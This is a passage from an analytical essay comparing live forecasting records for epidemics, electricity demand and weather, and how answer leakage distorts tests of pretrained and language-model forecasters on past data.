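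Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths over the 79 weeks to October 2021. They compared 27 models with a baseline that used last week's deaths as its median forecast and set its intervals from past weekly changes. After adjusting for the difficulty of what each model had forecast, 18 of the 27 had a better (lower) weighted interval score than the baseline. The baseline was hardest to beat at short range, where only 11 models had a better average score one week ahead, compared with 19 at four weeks.

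The hub's ensemble, which combined all eligible forecasts, scored 39% better than the baseline, and the best individual model scored 37% better. The ensemble had the best forecast for a given place and week less often than any other model. But it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. A health department that has to choose a forecast in advance would probably value this reliability more than occasionally having the best forecast.

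Most teams were overconfident. Only three of the 28 models had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes. The ensemble's intervals contained 90%, the baseline's 88%, and the worst model's 31%. More data did not guarantee better forecasts, since three of the seven best individual models used only reported cases, hospitalisations and deaths.

The averages don't show how forecasts erred when the trend changed. Models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During selected waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but the intervals were very wide. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had average scores 2.9 to 4 times as bad at 20 weeks as at one week, mostly because they had underestimated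 how far deaths might rise.

### COVID-19 cases

Case forecasts would have been more useful than death forecasts, because cases rise first, but they were much less accurate. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million of them. Only 7 of 22 sets of forecasts beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the whole country. The share of outcomes that fell within the 95% intervals dropped below 50% as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's intervals for the following week contained less than half of the outcomes in states and territories.

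The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, at the start of the Omicron wave, the number of cases fell outside the 95% interval in most locations at every horizon.

Teams often recognised a trend only when it was nearly over. Lopez and colleagues sorted the forecasts by phase and found that forecasts of an increase were most common at the peak, when cases were about to stop rising. The baseline, which always forecast a flat line, was no better at predicting direction, but it beat most teams in rising and falling phases because its wider intervals better reflected the uncertainty.

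Deaths were easier to forecast than cases, partly because cases were reported first. Nearly all the death models used case counts, and someone who dies next week has often already tested positive. Cases had no equally clear early signal. A forecaster's record on one target can therefore be a poor guide to its record on another, even in the same epidemic.

One forecaster of case counts, LNQ-ens1, did much better. It combined three machine-learning models, using weights the team chose by hand each week, and its 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its record doesn't include two of the hardest periods.

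### Influenza, and forecasts built by AI

Influenza returns every winter, which gives forecasters more history to learn from. The CDC's FluSight challenge has collected live forecasts for over a decade. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than machine learning and simulations of disease spread when teams forecast influenza-like illness, but that difference was not consistent in the more recent seasons, when they forecast hospital admissions. Ensembles did better overall, and the CDC's own ensemble was among the best.

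Some recent entries use the techniques behind AI image generators. InfluPaint, from the University of North Carolina, treats the future weeks of a flu season like the missing part of a picture and fills them in. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes InfluPaint's three seasons in FluSight. In the first, 2022–23, the generated weeks did not line up with the observed ones, which damaged calibration. By 2024–25, it ranked first of 36 models on the average weighted interval score but 11th on the score relative to other models. States with many admissions probably dominate the average score, so a national planner and a small state's health department could reasonably prefer different models.

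Google entered another kind of system in November 2025. A language model writes forecasting programs, the system tests them on past data, and a search procedure selects which ones to develop further. The final forecast combines the output of many of these programs. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) during the 2025–26 season.

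In April 2026, Google Research (2026) reported that its entries were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. RSV had no public leaderboard, so Google had only internal analyses for it. Nicholas Reich, who runs the two leaderboards, consulted on Google's project and co-authored the study. His involvement matters less than it would in a backtest, because the forecasts were recorded before the outcomes were known.

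An earlier Google result shows why live entries were necessary. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reported a score about 11% better than the CDC ensemble's on COVID-19 hospitalisations in 2024–25, using forecasts made after the season. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that Google had used the final hospital figures, while the CDC ensemble had only the provisional ones available each week. The two were equally accurate where later revisions had changed the latest figure by at most 1%, but Google's score was 31% better where revisions exceeded 25%. Only the live forecasters had to work with wrong latest figures, which mislead a forecaster much as a shift in level does.

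The live season is good evidence that an AI system can now build epidemic models at least as well as specialist teams. But it is only one season, and Bracher and Funk note that relative performance can change markedly over time. A season's average also doesn't show whether a model anticipated the turning points. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) warned that accuracy had again declined during rapid changes that season. For the week ending 28 February, that week's ensemble, which drew on 37 forecasts including Google's, gave a likely range of 4,100 to 24,000 national admissions, an almost sixfold difference.

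### Electricity demand after the first lockdowns

Lockdowns changed how much electricity people used and when they used it. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest to forecast hourly demand in an undisclosed city. It ran in March and April 2021 on data from that January and February. Entrants received one new day of data at a time and had about 24 hours to submit their next forecast. The contest used withheld data, so it was not truly live, but it reproduced the routine of a control room.

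The benchmark repeated demand from the latest complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). Only nine of the 20 teams that finished were clearly better. Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* reports that the winners' average error was 10.8 megawatts (MW), about 1% of the city's demand and 30% below the benchmark's 15.5 MW. Thirty days were too few to separate the teams in second to fifth place.

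de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, explain how they won. They trained several models on data from before 2020, using the calendar, weather and recent demand, and then let the models' coefficients change each day. A Kalman filter made the changes. For a single coefficient, such as the average level, its rule is

$$\text{new estimate}=\text{old estimate}+K\times\text{latest error},\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+\sigma^2}$$

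where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data and $P$ is the variance of the filter's uncertainty about the coefficient, including an allowance for recent drift. Suppose the estimated level is 100, the outcome is 140 and $\sigma^2$ is 100. If $P$ is 25, then $K$ is 0.2 and the estimate moves to 108. If the forecaster allows for faster drift and $P$ is 300, $K$ is 0.75 and the estimate moves to 130. With a constant $K$, this is simple exponential smoothing. The winners applied the same idea to many coefficients at once, including the effects of temperature and the day of the week. In their neural network, they updated only the last layer.

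The table gives the average errors, in megawatts, of four of their models. All the figures include a small correction based on the previous 24 hours' errors.

| Model | Before the break, early 2020 | Competition period, not updated | Competition period, updated daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent demand only | 27.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Linear regression with weather and calendar | 19.9 | 22.8 | 11.2 |
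| Additive model with curved effects | 19.3 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| Neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The model that used only recent demand was the worst of the four before the break and the best of the unupdated models after it, as the opening example suggests. The regression and the additive model forecast less accurately than the simple benchmark without updating, but far more accurately once they were updated. Information about weather and weekdays was still useful, but the old coefficients no longer matched its relationship to demand.

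A single reset was less effective, probably because behaviour kept changing after the first lockdown. The winners tried setting the filter to allow for a complete change on 1 March 2020 and then weighting all later data equally, which gave errors of between 14.4 and 35.4 MW. The fast updating in the table's last column worked best in this test period but not on the data before the competition, so nobody could be sure beforehand how fast the coefficients should move.

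The winners dealt with this by combining many versions, weighting each by its recent accuracy. In a simplified reconstruction, the combination had an error of 10.9 MW, slightly below its best member's 11.2 MW. Florian Ziel, who came third, also combined many models, with weights that he updated as new data arrived, as *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) explains. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an error of 15.0 MW even when de Vilmarest and Goude retrained it every day on all the available data, because three years of old data still outweighed the new.

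Human intervention made the winning entry slightly worse. During the month, de Vilmarest and Goude added and removed methods by hand, and on one day they relied entirely on the model that had done best the week before. They later calculated that their error would have been 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW if they had kept their first version unchanged.

By the test, entrants had about ten months of data from after the break. The contest therefore shows how well forecasters can work in changed conditions, but is weak evidence of how they would do in the first week of a lockdown. Farrokhabadi and colleagues also note that it is unclear how the methods would perform in a different disruption.

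### Google Flu Trends

A deployed system can become less accurate without any change as visible as a lockdown. Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate current flu activity from people's searches, a week or two before official figures appeared. Its developers had screened 50 million search terms against only 1,152 data points, which made chance matches likely. Google revised the system after it missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

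The revised version later made the opposite error. David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 it estimated more than twice the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. The researchers suspected that Google's own changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had led healthy people to search for flu more often. That would have changed the link between searches and illness, but the model still applied the old one.

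Official figures arrived every week, so anyone could have seen that the errors were mostly in the same direction. A simple projection from official data two weeks old had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232. The searches contained useful information, but Flu Trends needed regular correction against outcomes to use it. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

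### How quickly a model can learn a break

Supporters of newer methods can reply that these failures come from rigid models. They can argue that an adaptive model adjusts within days, and the electricity results support this. They can also argue that a large model trained on many thousands of series may have learned from hundreds of breaks what usually follows one. This is plausible too, since a model trained on many epidemics could recognise the usual shape of a wave from its first few weeks.

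The evidence on whether larger models forecast better is mixed. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that a large pretrained model beat the ensemble of Europe's respiratory forecasting hub at longer horizons, without any training on that task. A comparison with archived forecasts is fair, though, only if the model uses the data available on each forecast date. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) found that a tiny neural network had the lowest average error among models given only flu hospitalisation data, which covered about three years. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that current evidence doesn't show language models extrapolating numbers better than specialised models. Google's entries avoid this weakness because the language model writes a forecasting program that does the extrapolation.

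Any method also needs enough data to tell a break from noise. Suppose a forecaster's errors are independent with a standard deviation of $s$, and a break adds a constant bias of $b$. The forecaster raises an alarm when the average of the last $n$ errors is more than three standard deviations of that average away from zero. For an 84% chance of an alarm once all $n$ errors come from after the break, the forecaster needs

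$$n=\left(\frac{4s}{b}\right)^2$$

With $s=10$, four errors are enough to detect the bias of 20 from the first example, while a bias of 5 takes 64. A lower threshold would detect bias sooner but cause more false alarms, and a forecaster who reacted to all of them would be responding to random error.

The time it takes to collect four observations varies widely between settings. The electricity forecasters received 24 new readings a day, though forecast errors in neighbouring hours tend to be similar. The epidemic forecasters were predicting weekly totals, so four observations took four weeks, in which time an outbreak that doubles every two weeks will have quadrupled. Fast-learning methods may therefore do very well on electricity and still react too late to each wave of an epidemic.

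A forecaster can at least widen the prediction intervals while the new pattern is unclear. Adaptive conformal methods do this automatically, but only after some outcomes have fallen outside the intervals. Someone who knows that a lockdown is coming can widen them before it starts.

### Predicting the break itself

Anticipating a break requires information from outside the series, such as a planned policy or a new variant abroad. The COVID-19 hub asked teams for forecasts that allowed for all possible changes in policy and behaviour, but Cramer and colleagues report that most models were based on a single assumed course of events. Such a forecast can be useful for planning, but its intervals don't account for the chance that the assumption is wrong.

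Forecasting systems have had some success with breaks that recur. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* describes a system that combines Google searches with official health data to flag the start and peak of outbreaks in all 50 states. Running live in 2024–25, it detected 98% of outbreak starts and 97% of peaks. *A prospective real time early warning system to anticipate onsets and peaks*, an earlier account of the same work, reports an average of five weeks' warning before an outbreak starts. The detection rates are useful only alongside the number of false alarms, because a system that raised an alarm every week would detect every outbreak. Seasonal outbreaks come most winters, so the success may not carry over to a new virus.

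Experts' longer-range forecasts were mixed the following year. In August 2025 the CDC expected the combined winter peak in hospitalisations from COVID-19, influenza and RSV to be within 20% of the previous season's. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the overall peak was in the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected. A hospital planning total beds could have used the outlook with more confidence than one ordering treatments for a single disease.

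Forecasts of breaks are hard to score fairly. If an evaluator looks only at the weeks when a trend reversed, a forecaster who predicts a reversal every week may score best. It is also unfair to condemn a forecaster for a single miss, because a calibrated 95% interval can leave out a sudden jump that has a 2% chance of happening in a given month. This doesn't excuse the COVID-19 case forecasts, whose intervals were too narrow over the whole period as well as in the surges. A hospital that must be ready for the 2% case should plan for it separately, even if its forecaster's 95% intervals are calibrated.

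## Live comparisons of machine-learned and physics-based weather forecasts

Weather forecasting has no equivalent of a lockdown, because air and water follow the same physical laws as they did in 1979, even though the climate is warming. Forecasters can also check today whether yesterday's forecast was right. Machine learning has its strongest forecasting record in weather, where it had to beat much better forecasts than a naive one. It is usually compared with the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many meteorologists consider the most accurate in the world.

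### How a learned model makes a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses physical equations to calculate, in short steps, how temperature, moisture and wind will change in each cell. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Its developers train it on reanalysis data, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state some hours later. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error in these predictions.

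GenCast, from Google DeepMind, uses the two latest states and moves forward 12 hours at a time, as *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) explains. In symbols,

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\;x_{t-1},\;z_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the global weather map at step $t$ and $z_t$ is random noise. The model then uses its own output, $x_{t+1}$, as an input for the next step. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast.

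Running the model many times with different noise gives an ensemble of possible futures. If it rains in 15 of 50 runs, the forecast probability of rain is 30%. For temperature, the 50 forecasts divide the scale into 51 intervals, including the two beyond the lowest and highest forecasts. In a calibrated ensemble, the actual temperature is equally likely to fall in each interval, so it lies outside the range of the forecasts 2/51, or about 4%, of the time. ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, also varies the starting state, because nobody knows the current weather exactly. It takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*.

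Many earlier learned models produced only one forecast, trained to minimise squared error. Such a model predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to pass 100 km north or south of a city, the average is a weak storm in both places, which matches neither possible outcome.

### Forecasts up to two weeks ahead

*GenCast* (2023) compared the GenCast model with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on past weather. Even when every GenCast run started from the same estimate of current conditions, its average forecast was more accurate on 96% of targets, and its probabilities scored better on 97%. A target is, for example, wind speed at a certain height five days ahead. These percentages don't show how much better GenCast was, and many of the targets are closely related. The comparison also used a different record of the actual weather to score each system.

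In a later test, both systems started from ECMWF's operational data and were scored against the same record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for forecasts of temperature over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the operational version of GenCast scored 17% better than the physics-based ensemble on the continuous ranked probability score, and its successor, WeatherNext 2, scored 25% better. But a standard statistical correction based on the physics-based ensemble's past errors improved that ensemble's score by 14%. Weather services routinely make such corrections, so the corrected forecast is the fairer baseline.

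ECMWF has run AIFS ENS, its machine-learned forecasting system, alongside its physics-based ensemble since July 2025. ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* reports that the learned system is better on most measures of the weather, both near the ground and higher up. *Newsletter #185* puts the improvements at up to 25%. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that, when checked against weather-station measurements, the learned system was better on temperature at every forecast horizon but better on rainfall only in the first half of the forecast period. It was worse on temperature at a pressure of 100 hectopascals, about 16 km up.

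ECMWF also reports that, for several variables, the ensemble's spread is larger than its typical error, so its ranges are too wide. This is probably less dangerous than the usual fault in the M competitions, ranges that are too narrow, but it still makes the forecasts less informative.

These are ECMWF's own evaluations, but it developed both systems and has published results that are unfavourable to each.

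### Forecasts three and four weeks ahead

The advantage is much smaller at longer range. In August 2025 ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest, a live competition in which teams submit global forecasts every week for days 19–25 and 26–32. They give a probability to each fifth of the historical range of temperature, air pressure and rainfall (for temperature, from the coldest fifth to the hottest). The baseline is climatology, which always gives each fifth 20%.

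The score compares cumulative probabilities, so a forecaster loses less for a near miss than for a distant one. If $Y_k$ is the probability given to the lowest $k$ fifths, and $O_k$ is 1 if the outcome fell in one of them and 0 otherwise, the ranked probability score is

$$\text{RPS}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}(Y_k-O_k)^2$$

and the organisers convert it into a skill score against climatology.

Suppose a forecaster expects warmth and gives the five fifths, from coldest to hottest, probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. If those probabilities are exactly right, the expected score is 0.735, compared with 0.80 for climatology, which is a skill of 0.08. The best teams compete at this level. Their forecasts can be useful to someone who makes many similar decisions, such as an energy trader, but are a poor basis for cancelling a single outdoor event.

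In the winter season, 18 teams qualified for an overall score and seven beat climatology, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026). The other 11 would have scored better by submitting a 20% probability for every outcome. The table compares the skill of the LP team, from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, with that of ECMWF's physics-based forecast. LP ranked second for week three and third for week four.

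| Variable | LP, week 3 | ECMWF physics, week 3 | LP, week 4 | ECMWF physics, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Air pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

LP took ECMWF's physics-based forecast, subtracted the average error of recent weeks for temperature and pressure, and blended the result with an uncorrected version. This method involved no training, yet it beat nearly all the machine-learning entries, much as other simple methods did in the M competitions.

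The team that won both the autumn and winter seasons, MicroEnsemble, also started from ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes its leading model, MicroDuet. The model learns how earlier forecasts went wrong at each place and time of year, and blends the corrected probabilities with recent weather and climatology. In autumn, MicroDuet came first for every variable in both weeks. Its rainfall skill was only 0.06 to 0.07, but the physics-based models of all six forecasting centres in the comparison did worse than climatology.

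*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) found that MicroDuet was significantly better than ECMWF's physics-based model on all three variables. The best model that used no physics-based forecasts was significantly better than ECMWF's only on rainfall. Machine learning has therefore been more useful at this range for correcting physics-based forecasts than for replacing them.

Talib and colleagues also saw the rise from five skilful models in autumn to seven in winter as a sign that teams were improving their systems. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) later found that much of the growth came from new entrants and that the number of established models with positive skill stayed fairly stable.

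Forecasts this far ahead are difficult because small errors in the starting conditions grow, and small errors in the model add up over many steps. A better network can reduce the model errors but has little effect on how the starting errors grow.

### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast for every Atlantic and eastern Pacific storm every six hours and, after the season, compares the forecasts with its best reconstruction of each storm. The table gives average errors, in nautical miles, in the predicted position of Atlantic storms in 2025 (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). The baseline uses past storms and the current storm's motion, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere.

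| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind ensemble average | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Official NHC forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| HCCA, a weighted combination of models | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| GFS, the main US physics-based model | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 |
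| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 |

Three days ahead, DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's and about half that of GFS. The official forecast was slightly better at five days. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind had a smaller error than the official forecast from two to five days ahead. At three days, its error was 45.3 nautical miles, compared with 52.6 for the official forecast.

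The 2025 season was the first in which NHC forecasters used AI models in their daily work, so this was not a comparison of people and AI working separately. Some models' forecasts, however, often arrived too late to help. The 103 three-day forecasts covered at most 11 storms, because DeepMind's model was not available for the first two. Forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm also tend to share errors, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 103 separate forecasts would.

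DeepMind's wind-strength forecasts matched the official forecast three days ahead in the Atlantic, with an average error of 14.6 knots, but were worse at every horizon in the eastern Pacific. ECMWF's learned model forecast storm tracks very well but had basically no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Cangialosi and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model also had little or no intensity skill, so we can't simply blame machine learning.

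Early results for 2026 are similar. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) used figures from former NHC branch chief James Franklin to report on 10 September that DeepMind's track forecasts were ahead of the official ones across the two basins. A second good season makes luck a less plausible explanation, though these figures cover only part of the season.

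### Record heat, cold and wind

Average scores are a poor guide to how well a model forecasts the days that matter most. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first posted in 2025), collected cases from 2020 in which the weather broke the local record for that month. The records covered 1979 to 2017, the main training period of the learned models. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind, although one heatwave can produce thousands of cases.

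Over all days, most of the learned models were more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast, but HRES was more accurate on the record-breaking cases at almost every forecast horizon. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data, whereas physical equations still apply in unprecedented weather.

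Scoring weather forecasts only when a record was broken creates the same problem as scoring epidemic forecasts only in the weeks when a trend reversed. Statisticians call it the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the temperature on any given day has a mean of 35°C and a standard deviation of 3°C, and the record is 40°C. A forecaster who always says 35 has a typical error of 3 degrees over all days, but 6.3 degrees on the 5% of days that break the record. A forecaster who always says 41 has a typical error of 6.7 degrees over all days, but 1.1 degrees on record days. The second forecaster would do better in a test limited to record days, despite predicting a record every day and being wrong on 95% of days.

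Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran additional tests that counted false alarms, in which HRES still did better. Zhang then co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reached a different conclusion. The paper compared HRES with three learned models on 2022 data, using the same record of the weather for all four. HRES and Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft, behaved very differently.

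| Type of record | Model | Records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for every 100 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 99 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 15 |

For every 100 heat records, HRES caught about 26 more than Aurora but raised about 88 more false alarms. A city would therefore prefer HRES if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Biegert and colleagues found that HRES generally ranked first when they scored only the record cases, while Aurora generally did best on a measure that penalises false alarms more than misses. After they corrected the forecasts for systematic errors, all the models' forecasts were similarly informative about extremes,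 though those from Pangu-Weather, a learned model, were consistently the weakest.

Ensembles largely avoid this problem because they can give the probability of a record instead of a yes or no. On the 2022 data, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat three days ahead was 24% better than the raw physics-based ensemble's. The corrected physics-based ensemble was 14% better than the raw one, so WeatherNext 2 was about 12% better than the corrected version.

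Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on the forecast horizon, were hotter than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 9% to 16% for the corrected ensemble. Records occurred 48% more often than the raw ensemble's probabilities implied, but about as often as WeatherNext 2's did. These results are strong evidence against a general claim that learned models can't forecast record heat.

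The comparison also depends on which data are used as the true weather. For 2022, ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis contained 622,799 cases of record heat and ECMWF's operational data contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When record forecasts three days ahead were scored against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score than WeatherNext 2. When they were scored against weather station data, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the raw physics-based ensemble's, though half of the station records were hotter than every member of the WeatherNext 2 ensemble had forecast.

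The tests on record-breaking events used past weather, and the ensemble results cover one variable in one year. Newer models have trained on years after 2017, so some of the "records" may fall within the range of their training data. The evidence for learned ensembles is good for heat but still limited for extreme wind and rain, so a forecaster has good reason to keep using physics-based models as well for those conditions.

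### What weather has that economics and politics lack

A neural network can learn from a storm in 1985 because the physics of weather is stable, so a similar storm would behave in much the same way today. In economics, a change in policy or technology can alter the relationships a model has learned from old data, as lockdowns did for electricity demand.

Weather models also have far more data to learn from than models of the economy or elections. ECMWF trains AIFS ENS on reanalysis data from 1979 to 2022, which at four times a day amounts to about 64,000 global maps. Consecutive maps are similar, so these aren't 64,000 independent examples, but the same period has only 176 quarterly figures for a country's economic output and 11 American presidential elections.

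Quick feedback lets developers find their mistakes. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page has the errors of individual official forecasts going back to 1970. A weather forecaster can check today's forecast tomorrow. Someone who predicts a recession two years ahead waits two years for one outcome, and official statisticians may later revise the figures.

Decades of physics-based modelling have given weather forecasters strong baselines, so a learned model that beats those baselines is clearly useful. Physics-based models also help produce the training data and starting conditions for most learned models. Economists have no comparably accurate simulation of an economy for a network to learn from.

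These advantages are not enough if current conditions contain little information about future weather. The Quest teams had the same physics and archives as the makers of medium-range models, but most of the teams that qualified in winter still scored worse than climatology.

Finally, a forecast doesn't change a hurricane's course. But depositors who hear that a bank will probably fail may withdraw their money and cause the failure, and a government warned of a recession may prevent it. A model of an economy or an election would have to predict how people will respond to forecasts, including its own.

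## Tests on past data and the problem of leaked answers

Most developers test new forecasters on past events, because live tests on interest rates or wars take so long that developers may have replaced the system before the results arrive. Entrants to M5 could not have seen the hidden Walmart sales. But a pretrained model has learned from a huge collection of text or data before anyone gives it a task, and that collection may include the outcomes it is asked to "forecast". The model may also find the outcomes through a search engine, or infer them from how the tester chose the questions.

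A small amount of leakage can matter. Suppose a system averages a Brier score of 0.12 on questions it has to forecast and 0.01 on questions whose answers it has already seen. If it has seen the answers to 25 of 500 questions, its overall score improves from 0.12 to 0.1145, a larger difference than some developers have relied on when announcing human-level forecasting.

### Pretrained time-series models

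The neural networks in M4 and M5 trained on the series they had to forecast. Newer models such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2 train once on a very large collection of series and then forecast new ones without being fitted to them. Both are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models.

A user might supply three years of daily sales. The model rescales the values and cuts them into blocks, called patches, of perhaps 32 days. The network relates the patches to one another and produces quantiles for the following days, and the software then converts these back into units sold. The network's weights don't change during forecasting. The network can continue a weekly cycle in an unfamiliar series because its training data contained thousands of such cycles. Chronos-2 also accepts related series and information known in advance, such as planned prices.

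Transformers did poorly at forecasting at first. In 2022 Ailing Zeng and colleagues compared several of them with a one-layer linear model, which forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of past values. The linear model did as well or better on nine standard data sets. A transformer called PatchTST, which reads runs of consecutive values instead of single time points, soon outperformed the linear model. The transformers in the 2022 comparison had trained on one data set at a time, so the result is weak evidence about models that train on many.

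Two collections of past data now serve as the main tests. GIFT-Eval, from Salesforce, has about 144,000 series from 23 data sets, and fev-bench, from Amazon researchers, has 100 forecasting tasks. In late 2025 the newest versions of Chronos and TimesFM had roughly half the seasonal naive forecast's error on GIFT-Eval, measured across quantiles. On fev-bench, Chronos-2's error was about 47% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's and about a third lower than that of a combination of automatic statistical methods, which beat the seasonal naive forecast by about 20%. Some of the gap between Chronos-2 and the combination comes from tasks with extra information that the statistical methods didn't use, as in M5.

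Some of it could also come from overlap between training and test data. Researchers have a limited supply of public time series, and the same electricity, traffic and M4 data appear in many collections. GIFT-Eval labels models whose training data included test data. Fev-bench replaces a model's score on any affected task with an older model's score. Both safeguards depend on developers knowing and disclosing what they trained on.

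Checking for shared data sets also misses leaks between different series that move together. For example, a model might be trained on one region's electricity demand through 2020, then tested on a neighbouring region's demand for the same year. Demand in the two regions rises and falls together, so the training data contains much of the information needed to predict the test values.

Leakage probably can't explain the whole advantage. TabPFN-TS, a model trained only on artificial data, which contain no real outcomes to memorize, also did much better than the statistical combination on fev-bench. A firm can easily check for itself by testing the models on its unpublished sales figures, which are unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

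### How answers reach a language model

Language models are harder to test on past events because their training data includes reports of those events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways answers can leak into these tests.

Answers leak most directly through training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data are supposed to end, and testers ask about later events. But the date is a guide for users, and developers may add later material when they refine the model. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no information about any meeting that year between presidents Biden and Xi. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly described their meeting on 15 November. They add that newspapers had already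 been discussing a possible visit in October, so the model may have guessed the date.

Testing only on events after the model's release is safer, though it leaves fewer questions with known answers. Telling a model to disregard what it knows is a poor substitute. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found a 52% gap in performance between models pretending not to know the answers and models that really didn't know them.

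Search engines cause a second problem. A forecaster needs recent news, so the tester restricts the search to pages published before the supposed forecast date. However, website owners update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments on those pages show current news. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, with results limited to January to September 2024. They found a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

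Even an unaltered old page can reveal later information, because today's search engine selects which old pages to show. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 returned prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A forecaster in 2018 would have had no reason to read about it. Filtering out pages that mention later events doesn't solve this problem. It can also remove a page whose original text would have misled the forecaster, which makes the system look better than it was.

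The choice of questions can leak answers too. Suppose a forecasting site had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 can use this question because her death has already settled the answer. But nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer must be "no".

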